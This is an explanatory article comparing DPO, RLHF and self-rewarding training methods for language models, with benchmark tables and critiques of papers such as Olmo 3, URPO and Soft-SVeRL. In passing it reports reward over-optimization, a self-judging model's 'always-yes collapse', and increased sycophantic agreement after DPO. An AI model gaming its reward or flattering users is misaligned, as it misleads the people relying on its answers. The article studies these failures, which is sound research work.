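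Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested a wider range of abilities. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on the same preference pairs with DPO and with PPO, which used a learned reward model, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. Averaged over several datasets, PPO scored only 0.7 points higher. It did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3) but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5), and the two methods were nearly equal on factual knowledge.

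They also ranked four choices by their effect on the results. Better preference data had the largest effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. The choice between PPO and DPO came next, followed by a better reward model and then by extra unlabelled prompts for PPO. A larger reward model improved mathematics by up to 5 points but made little difference elsewhere.

Both methods used the same model and preference pairs, but they differed in how the reward was stored, where the answers came from and which loss was used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. It is still the closest of the comparisons to the choice a developer makes between DPO and RLHF, and the average difference in general capability was small.

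### Rankings that change with model size

Xiaoyi Li carried out about 240 training runs in one codebase for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, published in March 2026. The main comparison covered eight methods and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Li trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the same learning rate. The direct methods used pairs of the model's own answers, collected before training, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions.

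The table shows accuracy on new GSM8K problems. KTO, a method related to DPO, learns from single answers marked good or bad. Li tested three versions of GRPO, and the table includes the most successful one, which computes its loss token by token.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
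| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, token by token | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO ranked last at 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal.

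Answer format explains part of this result, because these scores count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. Li also reports a more lenient score that accepts a number in other forms. On that score, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of the five trained models with 81.0%. Supervised fine-tuning still goes from first at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion.

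At 3 billion parameters, the model solved 62.9% of the problems on the lenient score before training, but only 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. On the strict score, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning and DPO appear to help at this size. The lenient score isn't a pure test of mathematics either, because it can pick up the wrong number from a long answer.

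The single learning rate, 0.000001, is in the usual range for DPO but low for supervised fine-tuning, especially with LoRA. That could be one reason why fine-tuning added only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters.

### An online method's lead over DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. Both methods learned from the model's own answers, but GRPO used answers generated during training, while DPO used answers generated earlier. Their losses also differed. The paper describes no learned reward model, so the gap isn't evidence for keeping a learned reward in a separate network.

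GRPO's lead also depends on the version used. A version that computes its loss over whole answers reached only 39.6%, well below DPO, although that score comes from an earlier checkpoint. Another version collapsed to 5.2%. At half a billion parameters, even the best version was slightly worse than DPO. Li ran no online method on the two larger models, so the change in rankings between 3 and 7 billion parameters concerns only supervised fine-tuning and the direct methods. We can't tell from these runs whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

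The choice of method made almost no difference on tasks outside the training data. Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and on the general benchmarks HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge (science questions).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | – | 59.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% | 59.1% |
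| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 59.2% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 59.0% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 59.5% |

At 7 billion parameters, the direct methods also scored within about half a point of the starting model on the general benchmarks. Neither DPO nor GRPO measurably reduced general ability in these experiments.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about retention. Training was short and used a low learning rate, which tends to limit forgetting whatever the method. The three general benchmarks also require only that the model give the correct option a higher probability than the others, so a model could score well on them and still fail to write valid answers, as in Yuan's routing task.

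### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also compared the original DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times on GSM8K. None was reliably better than the original, which averaged 49.8%. Only SimPO differed from it by a statistically significant amount, scoring 11.5 points lower.

With 19 comparisons, at least one would often look significant by chance, so Li required a *p*-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference loss, averaged 53.9%, but its *p*-value was 0.013. Five runs per method were therefore too few to confirm a four-point improvement, and some variants may be better than the original.

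Average scores ranged from 41.7% to 53.9% even without SimPO, so the results don't establish Li's conclusion that the choice of preference loss changes the score by only about one point. IPO and Cal-DPO, two of the remedies for falling probabilities, averaged 52.4% and 52.2%, but neither scored significantly higher than DPO. Each variant used its published default settings, and tuning might have changed the ranking.

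A single run can be misleading. Li's program had ignored the random seed when ordering the training data, so repeated runs of DPO all scored exactly 51.2%. After Li fixed the error, three new DPO runs in the main comparison averaged 49.1%, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

### Changing one part at a time

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a family of losses, called RPO, that includes direct methods and at least one reinforcement learning method, so they could change the parts separately.

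DPO learns only which of two answers won. RPO also uses how much better the winner was, according to a target reward *r*\*. It trains the gap between the policy's implicit rewards to match the gap between the target's scores:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\;\approx\;\eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The constant η multiplies the gap between target scores. If two answers have target scores of 6 and 5 and η is 2, their implicit rewards should differ by 2. DPO is the special case where the target gap is infinite, and IPO is the case where it is the same for every pair.

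One version of the loss squares the mismatch, and another uses a KL divergence between the preferences that the two sets of rewards imply. Both also work with more than two answers. When the squared version compares each answer with the average of the others and uses fresh answers, it is identical to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality, so they could measure exactly how well each method did by that standard. The offline answers came from the fine-tuned starting model. In some runs, they did not use the large reward model directly during training and instead trained another reward model on its preference labels, as developers would with labels from humans.

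The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts, as scored by the true judge.

| Loss | Answers | Source of labels or scores | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Collected beforehand | True judge | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Collected beforehand | True judge | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| RPO, KL version | Collected beforehand | True judge | 72.3% | 81.0% |
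| RPO, KL version | Fresh | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| RPO, KL version | Fresh | Learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| RPO, squared version | Collected beforehand | True judge | 63.8% | 73.4% |
| RPO, squared version (RLOO) | Fresh | True judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| RPO, squared version (RLOO) | Fresh | Learned reward model | 56.7% | 53.8% |

Fresh answers improved results by 3 to 11 points with both losses and at both sizes, in comparisons that kept the loss and the source of the scores fixed. Training the policy on how much better an answer was brought no clear benefit over DPO's plain labels.

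Replacing the true judge with a learned reward model lowered performance by 18 to 33 points, far more than the gain from fresh answers. DPO did much better when it learned directly from the same preference pairs. Reinforcement learning over-optimized the learned reward model, whose scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

Swamy and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons as DPO. The quality of the reward model may explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues did not try to find the best way to train one. Their result shows that a poor separate reward model can cancel the benefit of fresh answers, but not that learned reward models usually do.

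All the win rates measure how often the judge prefers a model's answers, not whether the model kept its other abilities. In most runs, the judge also supplied the training signal, so the scores couldn't reveal answers that exploited the judge's errors. Sun and colleagues tried MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, but its scores fluctuated too much to rank the methods.

### DPO as a middle stage

Many developers now use both kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a similar order for Liquid AI's LFM2, which uses a form of DPO on partly fresh answers before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. According to Sun and colleagues, Meta's earlier Llama 3 recipe repeated offline preference training in rounds, with new preference data for each.

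Olmo 3 uses DPO to improve reasoning and other abilities as well as style. For the version that reasons before it answers, the developers took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9, because the contrast between chosen and rejected answers was still useful for training.

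The last training stage was reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Programs checked the model's mathematics, code and compliance with precise instructions, and Qwen3 32B judged its chat responses. The developers didn't train a reward model on preference pairs for this stage.

The next table gives results for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a version that answers without a long chain of reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and PopQA tests factual recall.

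| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised 18 of the 20 scores in the full set, and only IFEval and safety fell. Reinforcement learning then raised 16 of the 20, with especially large gains in mathematics, but undid some of DPO's gains in chat and factual recall. Similarly, a longer run of reinforcement learning on the reasoning version raised IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1 but lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 74.2 to 69.1. AlpacaEval 2 had been 78.6 after DPO.

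A direct preference stage can improve a wide range of abilities, even when all the answers come from other models. But the developers chose the learning rate and the amount of DPO data partly by scores on their benchmark suite, so the results come from a carefully selected run. Less careful tuning might do more damage to the model's abilities.

We also can't determine which method is better from the stage-by-stage scores, because each stage starts from a different model and uses different data. However, the Olmo 3 developers trained one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways.

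| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average | AIME 2024 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.0 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.2 | 82.3 | 77.9 |

DPO scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning on average, and combining them scored highest. However, these scores come from single evaluation runs, and the two methods differed in where the reward was stored, where the answers came from and which loss was used. DPO also learned from a stronger model's answers, while reinforcement learning had access to checkers. The comparison supports using both stages in this recipe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of putting the reward inside the policy.

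Broad benchmarks can also miss changes in behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs built from a strong and a weak model and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone, so the choice of data explains at least part of the increase.

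### Reinforcement learning with checkable and learned rewards

NVIDIA's recent Nemotron recipes give reinforcement learning a larger role. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that even a fairly short reinforcement learning run with checkable rewards matched or beat a model given prolonged supervised fine-tuning in every area tested.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning. The main stage uses checkable rewards on many kinds of task at once. Software engineering follows in a separate stage because attempts at those tasks are long and slow to generate. RLHF comes last, to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. Reinforcement learning therefore serves some of the purposes that DPO serves in a recipe like Olmo 3's. But according to Lambert, Nemotron 3 also used DPO, so the two approaches aren't strictly separate.

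The reward model in these recipes can be very large. For the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, trained as a generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text. It compared every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. The reward model that failed in the experiments by Sun and colleagues was trained much more simply.

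RLHF can harm other abilities even when the reward model is strong. When the Cascade 2 developers applied RLHF to answers both with and without a chain of reasoning, some benchmark scores improved slightly, but instruction following got so much worse that they could not fully recover the gains from an earlier stage that used checkable rewards. They therefore used RLHF only on answers with reasoning.

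Training on several tasks together can reduce such losses. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that it was more stable and led to less exploitation of the rewards than training on one task after another, which often weakened some abilities. *Olmo 3* reports a similar effect on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on a mixture of tasks achieved similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high.

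Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo 3's, which draw on answers from many teacher models, and may add less in cleaner ones. He also thinks most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. That is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning even if DPO preserves general abilities equally well.

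## Letting the model judge its own answers

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward doesn't need a second network for the reward, because a language model can judge answers in writing. Developers can have the policy score its own answers and then train it on those scores. Like DPO, this keeps the policy and the reward in one network, but the reward is a score the model writes, whereas DPO's reward is computed from the probabilities that the policy and a reference model assign to an answer.

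DPO's implicit reward scores an answer without the policy writing a judgment of it. To get a written judgment of two answers about cooked rice, a developer puts the question and both answers into a new prompt and asks which answer is better. The policy then writes "A" or "B", or a score out of ten, perhaps after some reasoning. This judgment can draw on the model's knowledge of rice and food poisoning, while the implicit reward depends heavily on wording, as Razin and colleagues found.

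A third kind of reward is the policy's own confidence, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or how often it reaches the same answer in repeated attempts. People sometimes call all three kinds "self-rewarding", but they carry different information.

| Signal | How a developer obtains it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Compare an answer's probability with its probability under the reference policy | What preference training changed |
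| Confidence | Read off the answer's probability, or count votes among several attempts | What the model already tended to answer |
| Stated verdict | Prompt the model to compare or score answers | How well the model can evaluate a text it reads |

### SELF-JUDGE and Self-Rewarding Language Models

SELF-JUDGE, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, reduces the verdict to one token. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B jointly to write the chosen answers from a preference dataset and to pick the chosen answer in a pair by writing "A" or "B". They then froze a copy of the model to act as judge. In the next stage of training, the policy writes two new answers to a prompt, the frozen copy picks the better one, and the policy learns from that pair with the DPO loss. The copy judges each pair in both orders, because language models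 tend to favour an answer for its position. It also serves as the frozen reference policy that DPO needs, so the judge takes up no extra memory.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, after training on two datasets.

| Training | Anthropic dialogues, labelled by people | UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.8% | 69.0% |
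| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 35.1% | 80.3% |
| PPO with a separate reward model | 33.5% | 71.7% |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.9% | 80.8% |

SELF-JUDGE won clearly on the first dataset, but on the second it barely beat DPO. Most of the gain on the first dataset seems to come from using answers the model wrote during training. Starting from the same judging model, DPO reached 28.6% with the dataset's pairs, 32.0% with answers written before training, and 44.9% with answers written during training. Lee and colleagues didn't run online DPO with a separate reward model, so we can't tell whether keeping the judge in the same model helped.

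Learning to write helped the model judge. On unseen pairs from the Anthropic data, a model trained to both write and judge was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a model trained only to judge and 66.1% for a conventional reward model. But learning both tasks initially weakened its writing. Before any preference training, it won 20.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while a model trained only to write won 24.8%. Training on its own judgments more than made up for this.

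On UltraFeedback, Lee and colleagues also trained a version to judge by one written principle at a time and to explain each verdict. Its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 84.0%. The explanation came after the verdict, so any benefit from it must have come through training. The explaining version also gained more from choosing among its own answers after training. When each model wrote 16 answers and chose one by a knockout tournament, the win rate rose from 80.0% to 88.4% for the explaining version and from 80.8% to 84.5% for the plain one.

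Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced the same year, has the model write out its reasoning before it scores each answer. According to Lee and colleagues, each judgment therefore takes a lot of computation, so the method works in rounds. In each round, the model writes and scores a large batch of answers, then trains on pairs drawn from them. The updated model writes and scores the next batch. SELF-JUDGE keeps its judge frozen during training. When Lee and colleagues used the changing policy as the judge instead, the win rate dropped slightly, from 44.9% to 42.4%.

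### URPO: one training loop for both roles

In self-rewarding methods, the model's judging can improve more slowly than its writing, and progress then levels off. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *URPO* by training both skills throughout, with GRPO as the only algorithm. Each batch mixes three kinds of prompt.

Mathematics and coding problems have checkable answers, so a program supplies the reward. Preference data become judging exercises, in which the model reads several answers and writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

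$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose people ranked three answers A, B, C, and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It puts two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so its reward is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. On open-ended prompts, which have no labels, the model writes eight answers and scores them together in a new prompt, and GRPO uses those scores as rewards. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model gets some practice at judging before its scores are used as rewards.

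The baseline also used GRPO, but a separate model scored the open-ended answers. This judge was trained on the same preference datasets and also wrote its scores as text. The mathematics figure below is an average over six sets of problems.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
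| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned first | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning data | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

URPO followed instructions better from every starting point, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Its advantage in mathematics is less dependable, since it was clear only in the first row, where the AIME score rose from 12.1% to 16.5%. Lu and colleagues report this as a 36% improvement, but they used two years of AIME with 30 problems each, so the gain is between two and three problems.

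Some of the improvement may have little to do with unification. URPO's policy trained on human comparisons, while the baseline's policy learned only from the separate reward model's scores. A fairer baseline would have also trained its policy to judge the same comparisons, while still taking its rewards from the separate model.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with one kind of data left out at a time to find out what each kind contributed. They measured how well it judged answers on RewardBench, where it had scored 57.2 before this training.

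| Training | RewardBench | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judge, preference data only | 83.6 | – | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 85.2 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| URPO without mathematics and coding | 84.7 | 43.1 | 28.6 |
| URPO without preference data | 62.4 | – | – |
| URPO with all three | – | 44.8 | 35.7 |

The AlpacaEval score of 44.8 and the RewardBench score of 85.2, which the paper's summary reports together, belong to different models. The model that scored 85.2 never trained on its own verdicts, and Lu and colleagues give no judging score for the full mixture. The best evidence about a model that did comes from the run without mathematics and coding, where the model still judged slightly better than the separate model.

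Joint training therefore improved answering slightly and did not visibly harm judging. The detailed scores don't fit very well with Lu and colleagues' explanation that reasoning practice improved the judging. The model trained on preference data and reasoning problems scored higher than the separate judge on difficult chat pairs (73.7 versus 63.8) but slightly lower on reasoning pairs (84.9 versus 86.8).

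Without human comparisons, the model trained with URPO barely learned to judge answers. The policy can act as its own judge, but it still needs a source of information about what people prefer.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. In each round, the model maximizes this reward minus the usual KL penalty, with the previous round's model as the reference policy. By the formula for the best policy, this raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales it.

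With β = 1, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round changes them to 66%, 24% and 11%. After three rounds, the first answer has a probability of 98%.

The theorem concerns prompts on which the final model is still unsure, meaning that its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. With *n* pairs of answers per round and *T* rounds, the share of such prompts is, leaving out logarithmic factors, at most about

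$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here κ₀ describes how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer, so it is 1,000 if top answers typically have a probability of 0.1%. The constant *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that *c* and γ are above zero and that the network can represent the optimum of each update exactly.

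The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as *T* grows. Fu and colleagues take this to explain why self-rewarding works, because extra rounds remove the effect of a poor start. But the definition of *c* includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The second term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first even when *T* is 1, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor start still weakens the guarantee through *c*.

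The guarantee is also very weak for long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Even if γ and δ were both 1, the bound would stay above 1 until each round had more than a billion pairs.

The larger limitation is that success in the theorem means the model becomes sure of its own top answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that always writes "Ages. Just smell it." meets this criterion perfectly. More certainty does have a practical benefit, because choosing the most likely token at each step is sure to find the top answer once its probability is above 50%. The guarantee doesn't carry over to SELF-JUDGE or URPO, because the reward in the theorem is a probability, while in those methods the model writes a verdict.

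### Rewards that sharpen what the model already believed

A second theoretical result, from March 2026, describes what happens when such confidence is wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study rewards that need no correct answers. In the main example, the model solves a problem several times, and every attempt that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. If the majority answer starts with probability *p*, the best policy after one round gives it

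$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

We can apply this to two questions with β = 1. In the first, the model has to find 15% of 80, and 60% of the time it gives the correct answer, 12. In the second, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. It gives the wrong answer, 10 cents, 60% of the time and the correct answer, 5 cents, 40% of the time.

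| Round | Average reward | Correct on 15% of 80 | Correct on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The reward rises steadily, but average accuracy stays at 50% because the model gets better at one question exactly as fast as it gets worse at the other. If it had started with the right majority on three out of four such questions, average accuracy would have risen from 55% towards 75%. The model could have scored 75% without any training by taking a majority vote. He and colleagues prove that repeated training makes the model certain to give its initial majority answer if the majority never changes, and they extend the argument to other rewards that measure confidence.

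Their experiments mostly support this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, training only made the model surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on majority votes at first worked as well as or better than training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tuned five such rewards and found this pattern in nearly every setting. With their most stable settings, the decline came after about 1,000 steps. The failures differed by reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the probability, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive ones.

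The theorem doesn't fully explain this collapse. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the majority-vote score. In seven models that He and colleagues trained with deliberately aggressive settings, reward accuracy instead fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Training on one problem must also have changed the answers to others.

This transfer can also help, since training on problems the model got wrong sometimes corrected its answers to other problems. Training sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 steps. In one set of 32, the model's majority answer was wrong on almost every problem, yet training on it still improved the model's performance on competition mathematics. So a wrong initial answer does harm mainly on the same problem, or when training is long and broad enough to change the whole model.

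### When the judge shares weights with the writer

He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods outside their analysis, but they showed that a written verdict can avoid the limit on confidence rewards. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then checked it in a separate prompt. It learned far more when rewarded according to its own checks than when rewarded for confidence. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just above 60% to over 80%. The model may have been confident in a wrong solution, but working through the sum gave it new information. Countdown suits this method unusually well because checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic.

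On less clear-cut tasks, a shared judge can become too lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions. They turned each prompt into a checklist, with items such as "exactly three bullet points" and "avoids the word 'travel'", and rewarded the policy based on how many items a judge marked as satisfied. With a separate judge, the policy can increase its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores higher, but when the same weights do both jobs, an update that makes the judge output "yes" more often also increases the reward. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

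They measured the outcome with IFEval, whose rules a program can check, so the scores don't depend on the judge.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy itself | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |

The safeguards were to keep training the model as a judge, partly on examples with known labels; to take eight votes on each checklist item; and to penalize "yes" verdicts on answers that failed overall. These stopped the collapse, at least for 100 steps, but they also introduced outside labels.

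In the row with the frozen copy, where the judge couldn't drift, the policy avoided the loss of almost 19 points but didn't improve. So the shared weights explain the harm in the second row, while the lack of improvement with the frozen copy suggests the judge was too weak. The two GPT-OSS judges were different and stronger models, so their results don't show that separation alone is an advantage.

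URPO also shares weights but reports no such collapse. It scores answers against each other, so the policy gains nothing by raising every score equally. GRPO has much the same effect in Soft-SVeRL because it compares each score with the group average, so URPO's constant supply of human comparisons is probably the more important protection.

### Separate judges that reason

A developer who keeps the judge separate can make it as large as the budget allows. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) use a separate judge in a method called RLLM. The judge is a language model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer. They first train it by reinforcement learning to match a stronger model's verdicts on answers sampled from the policy it will later judge. Then they freeze it and use its scores to train the policy.

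They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems without giving the judge the correct answers. The scores are averages over five competitions.

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training of the policy | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge its own answers | 37.8 |
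| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge the policy's answers | 43.4 |

A copy of the policy was a better judge than reward models with several times as many parameters. During training, the policy answered without long reasoning, while the judge could reason before giving a score. The same weights can therefore provide a useful judge if given more time to reason. In Soft-SVeRL, a frozen copy brought no improvement, so whether this works depends on the model and the task.

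Training the small model to judge its own answers hardly improved its accuracy and led to a slightly worse policy. The same training made the 32-billion-parameter judge about 10% more accurate, and the policy gained another 1.5 points. But training the judge on another model's answers led to a worse policy than using the 32-billion-parameter judge without special training.

The pattern was similar for open-ended chat, where Aggarwal and colleagues tested only the small judge. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9% when a copy of the policy was the judge, and to 43.0% with the better of two conventional reward models. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, using the copy raised the score from 6.4 to 8.5, while using either conventional model lowered it. On creative writing, one of the conventional models did slightly better than the copy.

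### Where unification limits evaluative judgment

One network can both write and judge answers well. In SELF-JUDGE and URPO, a model that has learned from outside labels and states its verdict judges no less accurately than a separate judge of the same size. The implicit reward's weakness on unfamiliar wording and the inability of confidence rewards to correct a confident mistake therefore come from those kinds of reward, not from using one network for both jobs.

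Unification limits how good the judge can become. A judge inside the policy is always the same size as the policy, so a developer can't improve it by using a larger network, which added more than 4 points in the RLLM experiments. Shared weights also let the judge's standards shift during training if there are no outside labels or checks.

How much sharing a model with the policy weakens the judge is still uncertain. RewardBench measures judgment on a fixed set of answers, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that the top public reward model on a successor to that benchmark hardly improved their policy in mathematics. A better test would be to train a shared judge and a separate one of equal size on the same labels, then compare how accurately each ranks the policy's newest answers late in training. None of these papers reports that comparison.

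## Acting well where the preference labels give no guidance

A preference label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. A labeller might have chosen "Three or four days, if you cooled it quickly" over "Ages. Just smell it" because it was safer, or because it was more specific. The label is the same either way, but the reason matters when answering the woman whose father has just had a transplant. If the reason was safety, the answer should warn her about his weakened immune system, whereas a number of days is enough if the reason was specificity.

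### The argument that unification limits discretion

DPO's implicit reward measures only how much training has raised an answer's probability, so it can't penalize a habit that training has strengthened. If DPO makes "three or four days" ten times as likely on every question about leftovers, that answer gets a positive implicit reward every time, including on the question about the transplant patient. A separate reward model could in principle give the same answer a low score there. According to this argument, a policy trained with DPO has no standard apart from its habits for detecting when a habit doesn't fit the case.

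The argument also applies to mistaken labels. Wenyi Xiao, Zechuan Wang and colleagues write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* that a separate reward model can reduce the effect of noisy labels, while a DPO policy overfits to the preference pairs it is trained on.

But a separate reward model learns from the same verdicts as DPO, and gets no more information about the labellers' reasons. It is also normally absent once the policy is in use, so even if it would have scored "three or four days" badly for the transplant patient, she gets whatever the policy writes. The reward model can therefore improve the policy's discretion only through training. Reinforcement learning may allow this because it can use prompts that nobody labelled, but the reward model's scores on those prompts are still extrapolated from the old verdicts.

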